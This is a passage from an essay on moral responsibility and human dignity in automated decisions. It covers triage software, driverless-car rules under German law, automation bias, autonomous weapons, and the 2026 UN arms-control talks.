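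Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a gap nobody needs to worry about makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This is largely a dispute over the word "gap". Königs defines a gap as a situation in which a machine's autonomy leaves no one to blame. He says that if the definition also required that someone ought to be responsible, he would conclude that gaps do not exist.

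John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes have to choose between moral claims that they cannot fully reconcile, and the choice may trouble them for life. Handing it to another person only moves the burden, but a machine does not suffer from it. A doctor who did not have to decide which of two children had surgery first might sleep better and stay in the profession longer.

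Sparing the person beside the patient a tragic choice is a real benefit, but a smaller one than it seems, because somebody still has to decide what the software should prioritize and so faces the same choice in a more general form. That choice is probably easier to bear in a committee room than beside a patient. The committee may even find it too easy, and choose priorities that none of its members would be willing to explain to a family.

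### The duty to explain

*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (DKI APCSS, 2026) points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, because fear, haste and poor memory distort them. A machine has the advantage that it can record the information it used and the options it rejected. The commander is still responsible, and this record provides the evidence for holding them to account.

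The triage software might have recorded that the man's pulse was normal and that it ranked him 23rd, while a doctor who had seen 40 patients in an hour might not remember him. But a record of inputs and outputs does not give the reason for the ranking. Matthias explains that people can test a neural network's behaviour but cannot read off what information it contains or lacks. The record would not show that the software had never learned to consider how a patient was injured.

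In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Elke Schwarz argues that responsibility is a relationship between people. She traces the word to the Latin for pledging something in return, and takes it to mean answering to the people an action affects as human beings, not data points. On this view, even a complete printout would not fulfil the hospital's duty to the widow, and whoever talks to her must understand the software well enough to explain what happened.

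### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats in the debate about autonomous weapons began to demand "meaningful human control" before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Philosophers have since developed an account with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the machine to respond to people's reasons, as Suryana and colleagues built their car software to do. Tracing requires at least one person who designed or uses the machine to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

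Neither condition requires a person to watch the machine or approve its actions, so the triage software could meet both unattended. It could also fail both even if a doctor sat at the screen all night. A surgeon would operate on the man at once because he will otherwise die. If the software relies mainly on his pulse, which may still be normal, it does not track that reason. Tracing fails if the medical director assumed that the developers had tested for such cases, while the developers assumed that a doctor would check every ranking.

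Himmelreich notes that his own definition of control is less strict, since it does not require the machine to respond to moral reasons at all. The two accounts complement each other. The director controlled whether the hospital took the risk, so she is answerable for it, and deploying software she did not understand is a good reason to blame her.

### A supervisor with seconds to act

A common proposal is to have a person supervise the machine as it works. According to Matthias, this is impossible when the machine has information that the supervisor lacks, or when it works too fast for anyone to follow. He adds that a supervisor can defeat the purpose of the machine, since nobody would need a program to diagnose lung cancer if an expert were available to check each diagnosis.

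Sparrow expects the same in war. As missiles get faster, a pilot may have too little time to decide, and an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its supervisor. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on software that marks each aircraft on her display as friend or foe. If the software marks an airliner as a bomber, her decision to fire will be based on that error.

People also tend to trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which participants monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some participants had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They did worse at monitoring than those without it, and missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong recommendations, even though other, completely reliable instruments contradicted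 them.

A doctor who spent ten seconds on each ranking could approve all 40 in under seven minutes, but she would not have time to examine any of the patients. A driver who has to take over suddenly has even less opportunity to disagree with the car. In both cases the person's approval adds little to the machine's decision.

A human operator adds someone to blame when an automated system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and in her analogy the operator protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A control-room light went out when the system signalled a valve to close, so the operators concluded that it had closed. The valve was stuck open,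 but early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. One of them held the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The pilots made serious mistakes, but years of flying with automation had given them little practice for when it failed.

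An operator can deserve part of the blame for a crash, as when an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's software did not correctly identify her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and investigators thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors brought no criminal charge against Uber. She was at fault, but Uber had given a bored person the job of catching rare errors, and anyone who knew about automation bias could have predicted the result.

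A supervisor with only seconds to act therefore does not normally provide meaningful human control. She can still be useful if the machine can wait safely for her, as a drone can when it circles out of range. If it cannot wait, the people who understand the machine have to exercise control before the emergency.

### How people blame robots

Sparrow finds it hard to take seriously the idea of holding a machine responsible, but participants in experiments do blame robots. Malle and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a version of the trolley problem set in a coal mine. A repairman or a repair robot can save four miners on a runaway train by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Participants rated how much blame the repairman or robot deserved on a scale from 0 to 100.

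Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, changed the story. In the earlier version, the single miner's death was meant to be a side effect of diverting the train. In the new one, hitting him slows the train down, so his death is the means of saving the others. They recruited 199 people online. The average ratings were:

| | Blame for diverting the train | Blame for doing nothing |
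|---|---|---|
| Human, 2015 study | 60 | 12 |
| Robot, 2015 study | 40 | 29 |
| Human or robot, new story | 41.6 | 21.5 |

In 2015, people judged the human much more harshly for acting than for doing nothing, while the robot's choice made less difference. In the new study, there was no significant difference between the human and the robot. Scheutz and Malle suspect that the change from side effect to means explains this, but they acknowledge that the 2015 story was ambiguous and that the new one emphasized saving lives more. The order of the questions also mattered. Of the participants who judged the robot first, 33% thought it was wrong to divert the train, compared with 24% of those who had already judged a human for doing so.

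*Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) uses a dilemma that avoids comparing action with inaction. Two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and a human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or both motorboaters. In the first experiment, 216 Finnish-speaking participants, recruited through student mailing lists, rated their moral approval of the decision from 1 to 7. When the lifeguard was a robot, they rated saving the fisherman 1.01 points higher than saving the motorboaters. When the lifeguard was human, the difference was only 0.31 points and could have been due to chance.

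Sundvall and colleagues ran eight experiments with 3,752 participants, and the main pattern held in a web survey of about 19,000 people. In one experiment, 186 participants judged an android with humanlike intelligence more harshly than a human or a simple drone for saving the motorboaters. When the people in the water were all equally innocent or equally at fault, participants instead favoured saving two over one. Participants therefore held robots to stricter standards than people, but those standards did not always favour saving the most lives.

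These results measure approval, which is not the same as blame. Someone can think that a lifeguard made the wrong choice in a terrible situation without blaming her for it. Sundvall and colleagues report that participants in the 2015 study thought the robot's inaction more wrong than its action, but blamed it to a similar degree for both.

A more important limitation for the widow is that Scheutz and Malle asked only how much blame the repairman or the robot deserved, not how much the robot's manufacturer or the mine's owner did. If blaming a robot makes people blame its makers less, a manufacturer could benefit from giving it a face and a name, but if people still blame the makers too, blaming the robot does little harm. Researchers could find out by letting participants divide the blame among everyone involved.

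### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to ensure that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. The Act classes software that triages emergency patients as high-risk, so the hospital in the example would have to comply. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes and leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws.

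The oversight duty was due to apply to triage software from August 2026, but Medsker and Virmani report that a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed meaningful enforcement until 2027 or 2028. The EU has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault.

EU countries must apply the revised Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must pay for deaths and injuries caused by its defective products, even if it took every care. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product and takes account of how a system may change as it learns. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective.

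This would help the widow but would not guarantee her any money. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the software missed 2% of patients with internal bleeding, the rate its makers had stated, and doctors missed more, a court might decide that the software was not defective. She would then have to prove that the hospital was negligent or rely on a public compensation scheme.

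Since 2021, German law has allowed driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas. It requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. If a parked lorry blocks the lane, for example, the vehicle can stop and propose crossing a solid line. The supervisor does not have to watch every journey, and a vehicle that cannot continue safely must stop by itself.

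This is a sensible use of a human supervisor, because the vehicle requests approval only when it can wait for an answer. In a sudden crash it acts without approval, under rules the same law sets for unavoidable harm. The vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries even if no one was at fault, and the compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor. A family can therefore be compensated without first showing that the supervisor should have reacted in time.

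## Human dignity and decisions about life and death

The German law that gives driverless vehicles a technical supervisor also bars their software from weighing lives by personal characteristics, such as age, when an unavoidable crash must endanger one person or another. The ban reflects the first article of the German constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable.

Dignity in this sense is a status that every person has, however useless or guilty, and it forbids others to treat them merely as a thing or a number. Kant, the main source of the idea, held that a thing has a price, so something else can replace it, whereas a person has dignity and is irreplaceable. Using a taxi driver to get home or counting her in a census does not treat her merely as a thing or a number, because neither act denies that she has claims of her own.

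Suppose a machine's decision costs a man his life. Someone who appeals to dignity on his behalf may be making any of these complaints:

- The machine could not recognise his worth as a person.
- No human being considered his case.
- The machine, or the people who programmed it, weighed his life against other lives.

Each of these complaints can apply without the others. An officer who studies a file on one man before firing a guided missile at him has considered his case, although the missile recognises nothing. A doctor who gives the last ventilator to the patient more likely to survive weighs two lives without using a machine. A robot that treats casualties strictly in order of arrival does not weigh lives, but it may leave a man to die before any person has looked at him.

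### Heyns and Asaro on machines that kill

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations. In a 2013 report, he asked whether letting autonomous weapons decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong even if they one day obeyed the laws of war and saved lives on balance. In later work he argued that it was. He wrote that such a weapon represents a person as a set of zeros and ones. Its makers programmed it in advance, so at the moment of the attack nobody considers whether there is another way out, and the target has no one whose humanity he can appeal to.

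Heyns's argument depends on the possibility that a human attacker will see the target as a person and hold back. This does happen. The poet Robert Graves, a British officer in the First World War, describes in his memoirs how he once had in his sights a German soldier who was taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. A weapon programmed to fire at enemy soldiers would have fired. But Graves's reluctance did not save the man, because he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German.

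The philosopher Peter Asaro made a more legal argument in a 2012 article. A defendant in court can challenge a rule, or argue that it does not fit the case, because a human judge can understand the argument, whereas an automated process only applies the rule. Asaro concluded that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority to kill, however accurate it is. The comparison with a court is loose, since soldiers do not hold hearings and their targets can seldom plead their case. But the laws of war do require someone to judge whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm, and Asaro reads these laws as addressed to human beings.

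The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, takes a similar position. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports its argument that distinguishing civilians from combatants and judging proportionality both require "unique and irreplaceable" human virtues. The argument is more plausible for proportionality, which requires comparing things that have no common unit. Recognising that a man has raised his hands is largely a matter of perception, and a machine might become better at it than a frightened soldier.

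In an earlier statement reported by Vatican News (2024), the Holy See's representative said that machines merely make choices while human beings can decide, because a decision takes account of values and duties. Weizenbaum drew much the same contrast but swapped the terms, describing machines as deciding and human beings as choosing.

Nass (2026) presents the complaint about recognition in its purest form in *Machines must never decide over life and death*. He objects to giving the power to kill to a machine that has neither a conscience nor any understanding of human dignity. Ordinary weapons have no conscience either, so his objection must be that the machine takes over a decision that its user would have needed a conscience to make.

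### What critics reply

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied in 2016 that people often use the word "dignity" to end an argument without giving reasons. He would reserve it for grave wrongs to particular people, such as torture and humiliation. He doubts that an autonomous weapon violates dignity any more than a conventional one, since it makes no difference to a family whose house is bombed whether a pilot or a program released the bomb.

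Being killed by a person can be just as degrading. In Rwanda in 1994, many killers murdered neighbours they had known for years. Torturers often depend on recognising that their victims are human, because an object cannot be humiliated. Recognising a victim's humanity therefore protects the victim only if the attacker responds to it decently. A machine that feels neither mercy nor contempt removes the cruelty as well as the hope that Heyns describes.

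Another reply is that if dignity forbids killing anyone whose case no human being has considered, it forbids much of modern warfare, with or without AI. A gun crew that fires shells at map coordinates doesn't see the people it kills, and neither does a submarine crew that launches a cruise missile.

Heyns's supporters could accept this conclusion. Most countries have already banned anti-personnel mines, which kill whoever treads on them. Or the supporters could argue that the gun crew's commander has at least chosen a particular target and time for a reason he can state. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, relies on a similar distinction. It warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what they will hit.

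That difference is real, but it is one of degree. An officer who sends a weapon to destroy tanks in an empty valley during the next ten minutes knows nearly as much about the attack as the gunners' commander does. An officer who sends a drone to patrol a province for a week and attack anyone who looks like a fighter knows very little about the attacks it will make. The complaint that nobody considered the victims is much stronger against the patrol, and it is a better argument for strict limits on area, time and type of target than for a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets.

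In a 2019 review of the debate, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey found several ways in which autonomous weapons can offend against dignity, but noted that other weapons and technologies do so too, and that "dignity" has several meanings. She advised opponents of the weapons not to rely on dignity alone, since they can also argue that the weapons may break the laws of war, escape human control and make wars more likely. Her advice is sound, because the only reason Heyns's argument gives civilians to accept more deaths from human error is that some ways of dying are worse.

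### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 a man stole a motor glider, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He landed safely, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 were still recent, and the German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act. It allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them.

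Six people who flew often, including several lawyers and an airline captain, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the act allowed the state to kill them. In February 2006 the court declared the power to shoot down aircraft void. One reason was the technical one that the constitution did not let the federal parliament give the armed forces this role. The other was that shooting down an aircraft with innocent people on board would violate their right to life and their dignity. The court reasoned that these people could do nothing to help themselves, and that the state would be treating them as mere objects in an operation to save others.

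The court considered several arguments for the act and rejected them:

- The passengers would die anyway. The court answered that a life has the same protection however little of it is left. It added that people on the ground can rarely be certain what is happening in the aircraft.
- By boarding, passengers accept the risk that the state will shoot them down. The court considered this an unrealistic fiction.
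- The passengers have become part of a weapon. The court replied that this reasoning openly treats them as things.

The ruling would be different if only the hijackers were on board. They are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning back, so the court thought shooting them down would treat them as people who answer for what they do.

The ruling sets no number of people on the ground above which the state may shoot down an aircraft carrying innocent passengers. If an aircraft with 100 such passengers is heading for a full stadium, the state must try everything else, and if that fails, it must let the aircraft hit the stadium. Many people find this intolerable. But the ruling concerns a deliberate attack by the state that would almost certainly kill everyone on board, and few emergencies resemble that.

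### The German rules for driverless cars

An ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister in 2016 had to decide how far this reasoning applies to cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired the commission. Its 2017 report contains 20 rules, two of which concern unavoidable harm to people.

Rule 8 holds that a genuine choice between one human life and another depends on the actual situation, so nobody can standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. The commission warned against copying the criminal law here. The German jurist Josef Kohler argued in 1915 that a court should certainly not punish a driver who cannot stop and steers into one person instead of another. But a court can forgive a driver afterwards because it knows what happened, while a programmer has to instruct thousands of cars beforehand.

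Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features, including age, sex and physical or mental condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, the people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who have no part in them. For example, a car would not be allowed to swerve onto the pavement and hit a woman waiting there to save two people in the road.

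It is hard to see how a car can reduce the number of injuries without ever offsetting victims, and the commission's explanation does not resolve this. In one passage the commission follows the 2006 ruling and refuses to weigh lives against each other even in an emergency, but in another it suggests that minimising the number of victims could be in everybody's interest. It admits that its experts disagreed about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the car can spare some of them.

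Parliament left this dispute unresolved. The Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system must choose between harms, it has to give human life the highest priority. If every option puts human lives at risk, it may not weigh them differently based on personal characteristics. The act neither forbids nor requires the car to spare the larger number.

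A 2022 decree added a rule that people outside the vehicle must not get less protection than its occupants. German lawyers call it the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative had said that the company's cars would put the occupants first. EU rules for fully automated vehicles, also from 2022, contain the same two prohibitions.

Suppose the brakes of a driverless car fail as it approaches five people in the road, and it could swerve towards one other person there. The act forbids the car to take into account that the one is a child, that the five are elderly, or that any of them is disabled. The manufacturer may decide whether five lives count for more than one, unless a court finds that the general duty to reduce harm settles the question.

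### Victims whom nobody has identified

Christoph Lütge, a philosopher who sat on the commission, argues that sacrificing identified people differs from programming a car in general. When the minister orders an aircraft shot down, particular people are on board, but when a programmer writes a car's software, nobody knows who will be in its path. A rule that reduces the number of victims lowers the risk for everyone, including those it eventually harms. Similarly, a vaccine may injure a few people, but because nobody knows in advance who they will be, it can still be in each person's interest to have it.

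This works only if the rule lowers everyone's risk. Suppose that in emergencies like the one with the failed brakes, a road user is in the larger group with probability *L* and in the smaller group with probability *S*, and the car kills the group it hits. Her risk of being killed would be (*L* + *S*)/2 if the car chose at random and *S* if it always spared the larger group. She benefits from the rule only if *L* is greater than *S*.

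These invented figures, per hundred million journeys, compare two people:

| | In larger group (*L*) | In smaller group (*S*) | Risk if car chooses at random | Risk if car spares larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter who shares a car | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cyclist who rides alone | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The rule halves the commuter's risk and doubles the cyclist's. The commission was thinking of programming that reduces every road user's risk equally, which this rule does not do. The cyclist can fairly complain that it benefits other people at her expense. A legislator could address her complaint by adding extra protection for people outside vehicles, but would then have to decide how many passengers' lives that protection is worth.

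The contrast between the car and the aircraft also has a problem. The court struck down the Aviation Security Act even though it too was a general rule, passed by parliament before anyone knew who would be on a hijacked aircraft. The people who challenged it were not identified victims either. Most people both fly and spend time in buildings that a hijacker might attack, so the act too might have lowered the risk for nearly everyone.

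The better grounds for treating the car differently are that its victims might survive and that it is not attacking anyone. Lütge could add that no minister looks at a passenger list and gives an order. But that means nobody considers the victims' cases, which is Heyns and Asaro's objection to autonomous weapons. Having a person consider the five and the one before the car chose would address that objection, but it would also make the choice much more like the order that the court condemned.

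Lando Kirchmair, the legal scholar who defended trolley cases with Norbert Paulo, criticises the German act for not addressing whether cars should spare the larger group. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life, and he argues that a state fails in this duty if it leaves the choice to carmakers. They have little reason to discuss dilemmas in public, since either answer could drive away customers. If the law sets no rule and cars stay on course or choose at random, more people will die than if cars spare the larger group, and the state has to justify those deaths too.

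Kirchmair also thinks the hijacked aircraft is a misleading model, because a car usually compares probabilities of avoiding harm and everyone who uses the road shares its dangers. He cites a European Court of Human Rights judgment on the 2002 Moscow theatre siege, in which Russian forces pumped in gas that disabled the hostage-takers but also killed many hostages. The court accepted the use of the gas, partly because the hostages had a real chance of survival. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was meant to save the people it endangered, which is not true of a car that swerves towards someone who was safe.

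His criticism of the act's silence is convincing, because someone has to decide what counts as less harm, and parliament has a better claim to do so than a manufacturer. A defender of the act can answer that cars cannot yet count people reliably enough to apply a precise rule, but that limitation only justifies starting with a simple rule and revising it, not omitting one altogether.

Kirchmair goes further than his argument about probabilities allows when he suggests that the duty to protect life might favour the larger group even if the people in the smaller group were almost certain to die. That would make the case of the car much more like that of the aircraft, and the constitutional court might strike down a German law that required the car to swerve. Countries whose constitutions do not give dignity the same absolute protection have more freedom to adopt his suggestion.

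### Weapons, crashes and triage

The objection that a machine cannot recognise a person's worth is most serious when the machine is built to kill. A weapon that targets people strikes because it detects them. A car's software also reduces a pedestrian to data, such as her shape, position and speed, but it uses the data to avoid her, which is no insult to her if the car stops. The objection does not apply to a weapon that shoots down incoming missiles, unless it mistakes an airliner for a missile.

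The time available matters more for the complaint that nobody considered the case. A human driver half a second from a collision cannot consider anyone's case, so a person in the road loses no consideration if a machine is driving instead. If a drone can circle for ten minutes but fires without a human being asked, its target loses the chance to have someone consider the case. The hospital's bus-crash patients fall in between, since a nurse might have had a minute to look at a man whom the software had told to wait.

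German law on triage reflects this concern. In December 2021 the constitutional court ruled that the state had to protect disabled people from discrimination if intensive-care beds ran short in the pandemic. Parliament responded in 2022 with a law that required two experienced specialists to agree on who got a bed and let them consider only patients' current chance of short-term survival. The court struck the law down in 2025 because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. Requiring two specialists to agree was still a good rule for a ward where decisions take hours, but at a roadside with 40 casualties, people could die while the specialists reached agreement.

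All three settings involve weighing lives, and did so before machines were introduced. The laws of war already require commanders to compare civilian deaths with military advantage, and Arkin's table of acceptable harm is only a written form of that comparison. Dignity forbids counting one civilian for less than another because of who she is, but it does not forbid comparing civilian deaths with military advantage outright. If it did, bombing a factory with a night watchman inside could never be lawful.

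In triage, somebody has to go first when there are fewer operating theatres than patients. A doctor who treats the most urgent case does not use the other patients as a means to an end, and they keep an equal claim to the next free theatre. This is very different from shooting down an aircraft. Taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with better prospects is more like shooting down an aircraft, because it removes something that is keeping the first patient alive. The 2022 law banned this even when it would have saved more people.

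When a driverless car is bound to hit one of two people already in its path, sparing one of them resembles triage, but swerving towards someone who was safe resembles the aircraft case. A program that only added up expected injuries would treat the two cases alike, as would the Munich planner's risk formulas. The last part of Rule 9 is meant to distinguish them, and it deserved a place in the act.

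### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and those that target people. An ICRC expert said that weapons that target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". In August 2026 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general jointly warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" by letting machines target humans autonomously (Silverman, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, 2026).

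Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October 2026 to move to negotiations on an instrument. Nine countries abstained and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

The vote did not bind the convention's members, who met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 countries on that side halfway through the conference. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), that figure includes countries that were only open to negotiating one. The United States preferred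 voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons.

Løvold (2026) describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. The members instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and the members will decide only after that whether it should be legally binding.

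The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. The ICRC has the better case, because any member can still block a binding text in 2028, and the two years of work do not have to produce a ban on targeting people.

Among the convention's members, the Holy See has made dignity most central to its position. Its paper for the conference has one section on human dignity and the ethics of these weapons and another on upholding dignity in future, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In the paper, the Holy See calls for a moratorium and for a ban on weapons that target human beings or that can be expected to cause accidental casualties. The second part of that ban is very broad, because almost any explosive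 weapon can be expected to kill someone by accident eventually.

According to Jurist, the majority relied mainly on a different argument, that the makers of the laws of war did not have automated targeting in mind. This is close to what Sharkey advised. A government can support limits on autonomous weapons because it doubts that they will comply with the law, without having to share the Vatican's view of what a human being is.

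Løvold, who clearly favours a treaty, concludes that countries which want binding rules must now seek them elsewhere. Countries dissatisfied with this convention have done so before, negotiating the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside it and without the United States or Russia. More than 160 countries joined, but Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have since left because they fear a Russian attack.
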